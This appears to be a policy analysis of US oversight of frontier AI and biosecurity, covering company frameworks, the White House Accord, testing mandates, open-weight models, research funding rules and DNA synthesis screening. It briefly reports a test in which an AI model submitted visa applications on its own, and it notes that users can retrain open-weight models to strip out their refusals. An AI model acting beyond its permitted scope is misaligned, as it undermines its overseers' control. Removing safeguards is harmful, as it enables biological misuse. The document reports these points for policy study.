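Evaluators must be free to publish conclusions the company dislikes. A company that chooses, pays and can dismiss its evaluator is able to influence the result, even if it never does. Some biological details should stay secret, so it might be sensible to publish the conclusion and keep the supporting evidence confidential.

### The options compared

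The main options differ most in what happens when a developer does not do what it should.

| Option | Status | Who does what | If a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, May 2026 | Company policy | OpenAI assesses and reduces the risks of its own models | OpenAI decides what to do |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary agreement | Six companies set up internal controls and hire auditors | No legal penalty |
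| Executive order, June 2026 | Executive policy | Developers may offer early access for a cybersecurity review | The government cannot block the release |
| Bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Pending House bill | The Commerce Department would have a permanent AI center | Duties fall mainly on the agency |
| S. 3952 | Pending Senate bill | A Commerce Department agency would set standards and evaluation tools | Duties fall mainly on the agency |
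| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Company recommendation | Developers would test models, reduce catastrophic risks and publish their findings | They would answer to a government agency |
| California's frontier AI law | State law | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Company frameworks

OpenAI's May 2026 framework describes how the company assesses and reduces four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A company framework has advantages because the developer knows its model better than anyone else, can act before regulators learn of a problem, and can replace a test as soon as advances in models make it obsolete.

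A developer can easily replace its own safety commitments. As the Belfer Center notes, nobody requires an outside audit of developers' safety frameworks, the government doesn't check whether a model has reached a threshold, and a company faces no consequence for weakening a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy, replacing commitments to pause with reporting and planned risk reduction. OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 model in 2025 without publishing a safety report.

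A company may have a decent reason to drop a commitment to pause, since pausing alone could put a less careful competitor in the lead. But a promise that a company keeps only while its rivals keep theirs gives the public little assurance, so the risk of falling behind is an argument for a rule that applies to every developer.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order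 and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The White House published the Accord's first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

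A company could therefore meet every December deadline before an auditor had examined a single model. "Auditor" can also mean different things. One auditor might check only that a company followed its own procedures, while another might assess whether those procedures would catch a model that could help someone make a weapon. President Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023 had a similar weakness. Some called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. The new deadlines are an improvement because outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor.

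In October, the White House task force that negotiated the dates also told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their models, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A State Department spokesman told Semafor that the task force did this because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The request seems aimed at models that act on their own, so it is unclear whether a company would have to report a scientist who misused a model that worked as intended.

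The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. The House Intelligence Committee oversees his office, which gives it a means of scrutinizing AI testing that it would otherwise lack. The committee could ask Clayton whether any auditor has examined biological risk and what the auditor found. Members might also ask about a possible conflict of interest, since the agencies Clayton coordinates want to use these companies' models.

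### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could do some of this testing and oversight. The Biden administration called it the AI Safety Institute. In a 2024 memorandum, President Biden told NIST to test whether models could help people develop biological and chemical weapons. The Trump administration's nonbinding AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for the same kinds of danger.

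The center depends on each administration and each year's budget, not on contracts from developers as a hired auditor does. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended giving the center at least $8 million a year, or four fifths of the 2026 maximum, just to develop safety standards for AI in biology and promote good practice.

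In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the center into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal year 2032. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the amount "insufficient." He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Putting the center into law would make it harder for a president to close, but would not by itself require developers to give it their models.

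S. 3952 would have NIST set standards and create evaluation tools for AI. The Congressional Research Service lists the bill as a way to guard against the unintended use of AI to develop chemical, biological and other threats. Common tests would be useful even if they were voluntary. Companies now set their own thresholds, which makes it hard to compare OpenAI's "High" rating with Anthropic's CB-1. Common tests would also give auditors a standard to check against.

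### Making tests compulsory

In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposal that governments require frontier AI developers, including Anthropic, to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and be accountable to a government agency. The proposal covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI, and the automation of research. Its effect would depend largely on whether the agency could overrule a developer's interpretation of its own test results. Without that power, the law would mostly formalize what companies already do.

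The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends that the government define the safety outcomes it wants and license private auditors to enforce them, using technical standards from NIST or the center. An auditor that approved a dangerous model could presumably lose its license, which would give it a reason to resist pressure from clients. Auditors may be scarce because few organizations employ both AI engineers and biologists who understand weapons. Developers might also look for lenient auditors unless the government decided which auditor each company used.

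Congress has not come close to passing anything this strong. The pending bills on AI and biology mostly ask agencies to study the problem. S. 501 would require HHS to write a strategy for AI-related health threats, and H.R. 1736 would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess how terrorists might use generative AI. Neither would require developers to test models or report incidents. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broader framework that covers frontier model safety. It would also establish the center in law and override many state AI laws.

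Those state laws impose most of the existing binding duties. California's law, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 24 hours if a threat is imminent and within 15 days otherwise. New York's law, enacted in December 2025, requires large developers to disclose a safety protocol before deploying a new frontier model, keep detailed test results, and put safeguards in place against unreasonable risk.

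California's law doesn't ban a model that fails its tests. The maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue, so publicity may deter companies more than the fine does. Unlike the Accord, though, the law makes it illegal to miss a reporting deadline.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." Its proposed framework contained no safeguards against biological risks. A single national standard would make sense for a danger that crosses state borders and would be easier for developers to follow. But overriding the state laws without replacing them would remove most of the safety measures that American developers are now required to follow.

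### Panjabi's triggers

Raj Panjabi, who was a White House biosecurity official under Biden, thinks the government should decide in advance what evidence would make it act. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he describes a night in 2023 when he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread from person to person. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from previous years and found nothing unusual.

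He criticizes the Accord for leaving companies to determine when a risk has become serious enough to act on. For AI he proposes three triggers, each paired with an action:

| Trigger | Paired action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced biological expertise uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgment | Independent evaluators red-team models before release |
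| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers of biological design tools add watermarks and tracing |
| Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Screening expands at DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers |

A model that merely answered a dangerous question would not set off any of these triggers. This seems right, because many novices in the 2025 laboratory trial had good information and still failed. Agreeing on triggers early also makes it harder for a company or an administration to explain away bad news once money and reputations are at stake.

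The weakness is in the actions paired with the triggers. In the bird flu case, the trigger would have led to a decision to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments. The actions Panjabi proposes for AI are mostly measures the government would already need to notice the trigger. Without watermarks, a DNA supplier might not recognize that AI had designed a sequence, and without independent testing, a novice's success might go undetected. It would make more sense to require these measures now and attach a separate consequence to each trigger, such as suspending general access to the model involved.

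The triggers also need more precise wording. Officials could disagree, for example, about whether the OpenAI model's DNA assembly on a laboratory robot proves that AI has reduced the need for hands-on experience or is just a single demonstration. A workable trigger would name the task, the number of successes required and the person who decides whether they have been met.

### The Gates letter

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published *My open letter to Congress about AI* on December 4, 2026, addressed to the Congress that takes office in January. The letter lists seven steps for lawmakers to begin that month, two of which bear directly on biological threats. One would require developers to share safety evaluations before release and report serious incidents, and would give regulators new powers, according to *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026).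 The other would strengthen defenses against biological attacks and cyberattacks, partly through an early warning system that uses AI.

Bill Gates worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. The abilities that make AI useful for biological research, he writes, "can also help bad actors attack Americans at an unprecedented scale" (Faisal, 2026, *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*). He also complains that it is often unclear who leads the country's defense against bioterrorism.

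Gates cites the five cases in Anthropic's September report as evidence. They support his request for incident reports, because the public learned of them only when Anthropic chose to publish them. They are much weaker evidence that a large attack is likely, since Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gates went further in September, arguing that AI had crossed a biological danger threshold early in 2026 and that leaving the industry to regulate itself was "insane." Panjabi agrees that AI crossed a line, but points out that this triggered no response because nobody had decided what the response should be.

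The same problem could arise with the letter. Congress would have to decide which models need an evaluation, which agency receives it and what result would stop a release. A duty to share evaluations would be useful even without the power to stop a release, but only if the agency had enough biologists to understand them.

### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards assume that the developer keeps control of the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't then monitor users' conversations, ban a user, fix a faulty filter or recall the copies. Users can also train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. In November Gates cited this as a reason for particular concern, according to 凤凰网's *盖茨批评特朗普政府* (2026), a Chinese news report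 on a Financial Times summit.

Oversight of open-weight models depends almost entirely on the decision to release them, because release is irreversible. Evaluators should test a model as an attacker might alter it, with its refusals removed, extra training in biology and access to software tools. A low score with the original safeguards in place would provide very little evidence that the model is safe to release.

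A developer may judge an open model only by what it adds to existing ones, as Reflection did with Beam. A regulator could also set an absolute limit so that small increases do not add up unnoticed.

Developers can reduce the risk and still release open weights. They can leave some biological data out of the training set, although a determined user might add it back. They can also offer the model through their own service for several months and publish the weights only if they find no serious misuse.

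US law has limited reach over foreign developers. All six companies that signed the Accord are American, and a Chinese developer could publish a model that no American auditor had seen. The federal government briefly planned to control exports of model weights, but the rule covered closed models, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could still test foreign models once they are public. Biodefense agencies would then know what an attacker can now use, although testing would not contain the models. For these models, the physical barriers of materials, equipment and skill matter more than any restriction on software.

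Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to an outside company, and a laboratory with little money can adapt one to its own research. Outside researchers can examine how the model works and find flaws that its developer missed. A ban on all open-weight models would give up these benefits to control a danger that probably comes from only the most capable ones.

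### Objections to mandates

Critics of mandatory testing argue that it would slow useful research. Vaccine designers and weapons makers ask some of the same questions, so filters strict enough to satisfy a regulator may block legitimate scientists. A long review could also delay a model that would help their work. The Belfer Center, which favors more regulation, accepts that overreaching rules could slow American biomedical and AI innovation.

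Developers can give approved scientists access that the public does not have. OpenAI, for example, has committed to restricting access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, and to sponsoring its use by approved biodefense organizations and allied governments. The Belfer Center suggests extending such programs across several companies, which could spare scientists from applying to each one. This would help well-known institutions most, since small laboratories and researchers abroad might still find it difficult to prove that their work was legitimate.

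Supporters of mandates also point to medicine, where regulation helped companies win the public's trust. The comparison is only partly convincing because a drug stays the same after approval, while an AI model may have a successor within months. Drug developers can also test for the effect that matters in patients, but nobody can test a model on a real attack. Mandatory testing would therefore have to be much faster than drug approval and rely on less direct evidence.

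Another objection is that mandates favor large firms, which can spread the cost of lawyers, biologists and auditors over more revenue. California addresses this by exempting developers below a revenue limit, but a small company could still build a dangerous model. A limit based on training computation can also miss dangerous models. New York partly closes this gap by also covering some models trained to imitate a larger one, if the training costs more than $5 million. Congress could base the mandate on what a model can do, and pay for testing at the federal center so small developers would not need their own biology teams.

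Large firms have also tried to shape the rules in their favor. OpenAI and Meta opposed a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, while Google, Microsoft and Anthropic asked for substantial changes to it. OpenAI has since urged the federal government to override state AI laws. Anthropic's proposal would bind Anthropic, but a company that already tests extensively would have less to change than a newcomer. According to Fortune (2026), leading AI executives have also asked Congress to make screening mandatory for companies that sell synthetic DNA, which would place the legal duty on another industry.

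AI companies' proposals may be sound, since the companies know a great deal about the risks and some are asking for rules that would cost them money. But Congress should be cautious about letting them choose the threshold, the auditor and the consequences of failure, because companies that control all three are still regulating themselves.

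## Rules for dangerous research, biological AI models and biological data

Company frameworks and the White House Accord mostly concern general-purpose models. Scientists who use a biological AI model to design an organism and then build it are subject to different rules, which the federal government enforces mainly through research grants. A July 2026 policy bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments on pathogens but exempts nearly all work done entirely on a computer. No federal law requires anyone to test a biological AI model before releasing it, and the main plans for restricting the most hazardous biological data are still proposals.

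### The July 2026 research policy

The policy began with Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which President Trump signed on May 5, 2025. In it, Trump accused the Biden administration of funding risky research in China and other countries with weak oversight. The order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to replace the 2024 rules on dangerous research, but the replacement came more than ten months late.

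The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism a new or stronger property. To count as dangerous, an experiment must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
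- weakening immunity to it or a vaccine's protection against it
- making it resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

The experiment must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences," such as heavy farming losses or an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Without this second condition, the ban would cover much routine work, because scientists often adapt viruses to grow in laboratory animals.

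The policy's ban is broader than the order that led to it. The order covered experiments that "seek or achieve" one of the outcomes, and the policy added experiments with a substantial risk of achieving one. It also added animal and plant susceptibility, and mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in normal life. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but in theory such organisms could threaten all life on Earth, according to the Chinese magazine 科技导报.

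Earlier policies relied on lists of agents, whereas this one is based on how risky the work is. That approach suits AI-designed organisms, which would not be on any list.

### Whom it binds, and the penalties

The policy applies to scientists who receive or apply for federal life sciences funding, institutions that receive it and agencies that provide it. These institutions must assess all their life sciences research, including privately funded projects. Each year they must tell their main federal funder about any privately funded work that meets or might meet the definition.

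The ban covers only federal money. The policy "strongly encourages" institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar procedures, and ignoring this advice could hurt their chances of getting a federal grant or contract later. The drafters acknowledged that stopping all such research would require a new law. The 2025 order called for a legislative proposal within 180 days to fill any gaps in the government's authority. More than eight months after that deadline, the policy offered only a working group to explore the options.

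Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must attest in writing whether the project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. An independent federal body then reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency on whether to fund it. Intelligence agencies must have an opportunity to give this body relevant information. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project falls outside the definition.

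Violators can lose their current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for life sciences funds for up to five years. The government may hold an institution responsible for a violation by one of its researchers. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act. Under that law, an institution that knowingly lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss. These penalties are heavy for a university, but they will not deter people who do not seek federal grants.

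The new system is not fully in place. Funding agencies had until November 17, 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their committees. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still advised researchers to watch for agency guidance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is continuing its pause on projects it had already identified as potentially dangerous until it sets its own requirements.

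### From a computer to a laboratory

Suppose a university team with a federal grant uses a biological AI model to redesign an animal virus, and the model predicts that some of the designs would infect more species. The funding ban does not apply while the designs exist only as computer files, because the policy exempts "purely computational" research, including developing models and designing new forms of biological agents. The university would still have to avoid publishing anything that compromised national security.

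The team then applies for money to make one of the viruses. The policy now applies because the project involves creating a biological agent, even though the design came from a computer. If relevant experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" that the virus will infect more species, and the consequences could be serious, the federal body must review the project. The team would have to propose changes to the experiment that removed the danger. If the team was trying to make a virus that infected more species and could cause serious harm, it could not get federal money.

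If an approved experiment unexpectedly produced a virus that might meet the definition, the team would have to stop immediately and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours.

Reviewers would have to decide how much to trust the AI model. If its predictions are often wrong, experts could reasonably judge that a wider host range is unlikely even when the model predicts one, and let the project proceed without federal review. As models become more accurate, the same prediction should lead to stricter treatment, so reviewers will need current evidence about each model's performance.

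The policy gives no reason for exempting computational work, but there are sensible ones. A design may not work, and the same methods help scientists develop vaccines and drugs. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration is also promoting AI in biotechnology through its Genesis Mission.

The exemption's main weakness is that a design is easy to copy, and someone without federal funding could build it. The policy's definition of serious consequences includes an "information hazard," which implies that information alone can be harmful. For now, OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in the life sciences.

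The exemption does not cover work involving an "entity of concern." This means research in a country of concern, such as China, or research anywhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The policy bars federal funding for all such life sciences research, even if it is harmless. For example, a grant could not pay a partner in China to run a computer model of crop genes. The rule would not apply to a Chinese scientist working in an American laboratory.

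The Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of state, agriculture, and health and human services must draw up the list of entities. The House Intelligence Committee can therefore ask the Director what evidence supports a listing. This may be the committee's most direct way to get involved in research policy.

### Researchers' objections to the policy

Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has argued for stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the government meant to discourage all kinds of research on infectious diseases.

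The paused projects provide some evidence of overreach. About half of the 40 projects that remain paused under the 2025 order concern tuberculosis, according to 科技导报. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden catastrophe. Agencies also stopped some antibody studies that had no direct connection to a pathogen. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious disease experts fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

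Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, has defended the policy by arguing that some research is too risky to pursue. Several of its provisions also address critics' concerns. The policy does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures, and it directs reviewers to weigh a project's possible contribution to them. Its definition of potential danger excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. In a declared emergency, or when research is critical to national security, agencies can request a review within 30 days.

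These answers are reasonable, but they depend on how reviewers use their discretion. A scientist who fails to recognize and report an unexpected dangerous result could lose funding for five years, which gives scientists a strong reason to avoid borderline projects. Agencies could reduce this problem by publishing examples of experiments that are allowed, need review or are banned. The federal review body must report publicly on its recommendations each year, so researchers should eventually have real cases to learn from.

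### Pannu's recommendations on biological AI models

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee held a hearing on AI and biology on December 17, 2025. Jassi Pannu (2025), a physician and Johns Hopkins researcher, argued there that policymakers had neglected biological AI models. In her view, these models could make the worst possible attack more severe, for example by helping an expert design a virus that evades vaccines. She noted that developers often release them without basic safety assessments.

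She made five recommendations to Congress:

1. Give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation authority to define the small group of biological AI models that pose risks to society.
2. Give the center enough resources to track the benefits and risks of language models, AI agents and laboratory robots in biology.
3. Have OSTP write a framework for controlling hazardous biological data.
4. Ensure that NIH's new biosafety rules address the use of AI to design biological agents and toxins.
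5. Pass a law on synthetic DNA that requires suppliers and equipment makers to screen orders and customers.

Experts have not agreed on which abilities make a biological AI model dangerous or how to test for them. Pannu wants the center to keep a list of "capabilities of concern," review it at least every six months, and develop tests to use before a model is built and again before it is released. If a model could reliably design many kinds of working virus, for example, the government might require its developer to keep the weights private.

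This approach would leave most biological AI models alone, which is a strength. But a model that designs harmless viruses to deliver gene therapy might also be able to design dangerous ones, so the list could still affect valuable research. A university laboratory may lack the staff to run the tests. And a list would not stop a release unless it came with a legal duty. For models funded by federal grants, agencies could create that duty in the grant terms, as they do for dangerous experiments.

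Pannu wants NIH to specify when a human biosafety expert must review genetic changes proposed by a generative model. NIH's current guidelines assume that a researcher chooses each change and can therefore assess its risk in advance, but a model may propose changes that nobody chose. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, not just engineered genetic material. The new policy would presumably cover an AI-designed virus once a laboratory had made it, but reviewing the design before then would be safer.

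In the published exchanges from the hearing, witnesses differed in emphasis more than they directly disagreed. Matthew McKnight of Ginkgo Biosecurity, which develops biological monitoring tools, focused on using AI to identify unfamiliar pathogens in samples and judge whether they have been engineered, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025). Better detection would also help against natural outbreaks, but unlike Pannu's proposals, it would not prevent an attack.

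The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Yvette Clarke (2025), argued that cuts by the Trump administration had left the country "less prepared for a pandemic threat than we have ever been." Her point applies whether a virus is natural or AI-designed. Rules for biological AI models would help little in an outbreak if health agencies could not respond.

### Opening most biological data and restricting the rest

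A biological AI model's abilities depend partly on its training data. Some developers have voluntarily left out data on viruses and toxins, but Pannu told the subcommittee that no government-backed panel had advised them on which data to exclude.

Pannu and her colleagues proposed five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, with stricter controls as the risk increases relative to the benefit. The controls would apply to a small amount of new, sensitive data, such as comprehensive records of how genetic changes affect the behavior of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Approved researchers would use the most hazardous data inside a secure computing system.

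The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose vice chair spoke at the House Intelligence Committee's first panel on AI and biology, also supports targeted controls. In its April 2025 final report, the commission described biological data as a strategic resource and recommended that a central office in the Department of Energy manage and store it. Legislation based on this idea would create a "Web of Biological Data" with different levels of access.

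The House Intelligence Committee wanted intelligence agencies to use the proposed web of biological data, and addressed this in Section 908 of its fiscal 2026 bill, H.R. 5167. But the web did not yet exist, and a week after the House passed the final defense bill, Pannu was still urging Congress to advance the legislation that would create it.

S. 4069, a pending Senate bill, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set definitions, standards and frameworks so that "certain biological datasets are ready for use" in AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2026 defense act already includes requirements for storing biological data from Pentagon-funded research in a form that AI can analyze, according to *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* (2025).

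Organizing data for AI and restricting access to it are separate tasks, and Congress should do them together. Consistent labels and formats make data more useful to vaccine designers, but also to anyone trying to train a dangerous model. Assigning access levels before releasing a dataset would be much easier than retrieving copies afterwards.

Scientists could object that access controls will slow work on the pathogens the world most needs vaccines against. As with restricted AI models, small laboratories and researchers abroad might struggle to get approval. Controls would also not limit access to data that is already public, and another government could release similar data.

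Pannu replies that researchers already accept limits on access to health records and human genetic data, and that these imperfect systems have not stopped good research. She also wants the government to support the secure systems that scientists would need. More than 100 researchers at a 2025 conference on biotechnology endorsed targeted controls, so some of the people affected support the idea. The objection about existing public data is harder to answer. It suggests that controls should focus on new data, and that their value will depend on how much better that data is than what anyone can already download.

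### Keeping US biological data from foreign rivals

Congress has done more to keep American biological data and federal money away from China than to restrict data that could help someone make a weapon. These goals overlap only partly, since measurements of a dangerous virus might contain no personal information. A database of Americans' genomes could reveal private medical information or give a foreign drug industry an advantage, but it would contain little about how to make a pathogen spread.

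Section 6614 of Public Law 119-60, the 2026 defense authorization act, addresses the protection of US biological data and is in the act's intelligence division. Section 6703 restricts intelligence agencies' contracts with Chinese military companies that work in biotechnology.

The BIOSECURE Act, in another part of the law, bars agencies across the federal government from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern," and from contracting with firms that would use those companies' products to do the work. Recipients of federal grants and loans may not spend the money on the companies' equipment or services either. The law gives the Office of Management and Budget until December 18, 2026 to publish a list of the companies, and the restrictions take effect only after the government revises its purchasing rules.

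Executive agencies have added their own restrictions. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred Americans from knowingly taking part in data-brokerage deals that give countries of concern access to bulk sensitive personal data. NIH has also limited sharing of human biological samples with China and other countries of concern, according to Mondaq's *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions*.

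The BIOSECURE Act could raise costs for American laboratories and drug companies that rely on Chinese equipment and manufacturing. Some of those companies may be developing medical countermeasures that the government wants, and a sudden change of supplier could delay them. Supporters can reply that relying on a rival for essential equipment is also dangerous, because in a pandemic that country might keep supplies for its own people. The phased start gives buyers some time to find alternatives, though a small laboratory may need financial help to replace a machine that still works.

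## Screening orders for synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment

The July 2026 research policy exempts designs that exist only on a computer, which can't infect anyone until someone builds them. Most laboratories buy the DNA they need from commercial suppliers, so screening orders can stop a dangerous project regardless of which AI model helped with it. From October 2027, laboratories with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from suppliers whose screening meets government standards. No federal law requires suppliers to screen orders from other customers, although bills in Congress would.

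### Why policymakers focus on DNA orders

Screening of synthetic DNA orders predates the current concern about AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that scientists made a virus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and that within a few years private groups had written screening software that suppliers could choose to use. HHS issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

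AI has increased support for screening synthetic DNA orders. Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, argued in June 2026 that AI now spreads laboratory knowledge that researchers once needed years to acquire, which makes obtaining synthetic DNA a critical point for safeguards. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices shows that such knowledge is often not enough, but the argument for screening doesn't depend on how much AI helps. A DNA supplier can refuse an order even if the buyer designed the sequence with an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards.

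Screening can't cover every route to a dangerous organism. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering a new sequence. Wormuth describes screening as one of several layers of defense.

### What happens to an order

Suppose a scientist at a vaccine company orders a viral gene. Under the new federal policy, the supplier has to verify the customer, perhaps by confirming that the scientist works for the company and that the company does this kind of research. The supplier also sends the order to a screener, which compares the sequence with known sequences of concern (DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins). If nothing matches and the customer is genuine, the supplier makes the DNA.

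This order does produce a match, but the match may be innocent. Vaccine developers often need parts of the pathogens they work against, and harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. The 2024 federal framework addressed shared genes by excluding sequences also found in an unregulated organism or toxin, according to Texas A&M's *Ordering DNA Synthesis Products* (2025).

Someone with biological training then has to judge the match. This reviewer might ask the scientist what the gene is for, or call the company's biosafety officer. If the answers make sense, the supplier ships the order. Otherwise it should refuse the order and report it to federal authorities such as the FBI.

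The supplier must keep the screening records and its exchanges with the customer for at least eight years. These records could help investigators trace an engineered organism to a purchase. The open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* argues that buyers who know this are less likely to misuse DNA.

The new policy also requires screeners to report flagged orders directly to the authorities. This makes it harder for a supplier to ignore a warning to make a sale, but it also means the FBI may hear about a vaccine scientist's order even if the supplier later finds nothing wrong with it. The House Intelligence Committee oversees the FBI's intelligence work, so it could ask how many of these reports the FBI receives and what it does with them.

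### The policy of November 5, 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening 15 months after the deadline in President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research. It applies to recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding, who must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers." Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

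NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, will do much of the work. It will write the standards, decide how screeners identify sequences of concern, and verify the screeners. It will also test screeners and suppliers by posing as an attacker. HHS and the Department of Agriculture will keep the public list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

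Benchtop synthesizers make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequences. The policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, but allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Machines already in laboratories are exempt, though the government encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins.

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be in full force in October 2027. Violators face the same loss of funding as under the July research policy. One researcher's violation can again count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control purchases centrally.

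*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy also doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding," so a late or small appropriation could delay the standards the rest of the system depends on.

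### Earlier rules and the industry protocol

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has a common protocol for screening sequences and customers. Many of the largest suppliers already screen voluntarily, which costs them money that less careful competitors don't spend. The White House acknowledges this problem in the new policy's preamble. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is not yet clear how the consortium will fit the policy into its protocol.

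The Biden administration's framework of April 2024 made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding. Suppliers had to screen orders, check customers who ordered sequences of concern, report suspicious orders, keep records and protect their data, according to the Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025). They could show compliance by publishing a statement, which no one was required to verify.

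The framework was also due to become stricter in October 2026, when its definition of a sequence of concern would expand to include any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even from an unregulated organism. But President Trump revoked the order behind the framework in January 2025, and that May he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Suppliers and universities then waited a year and a half to learn what the new rules would be.

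| Measure | Status | Whose orders it covers | Who checks the screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium's protocol | Voluntary standard | Customers of member companies | The industry |
| 2024 framework | Executive policy, now replaced | Buyers with federal life sciences funding | Suppliers attest to their own compliance |
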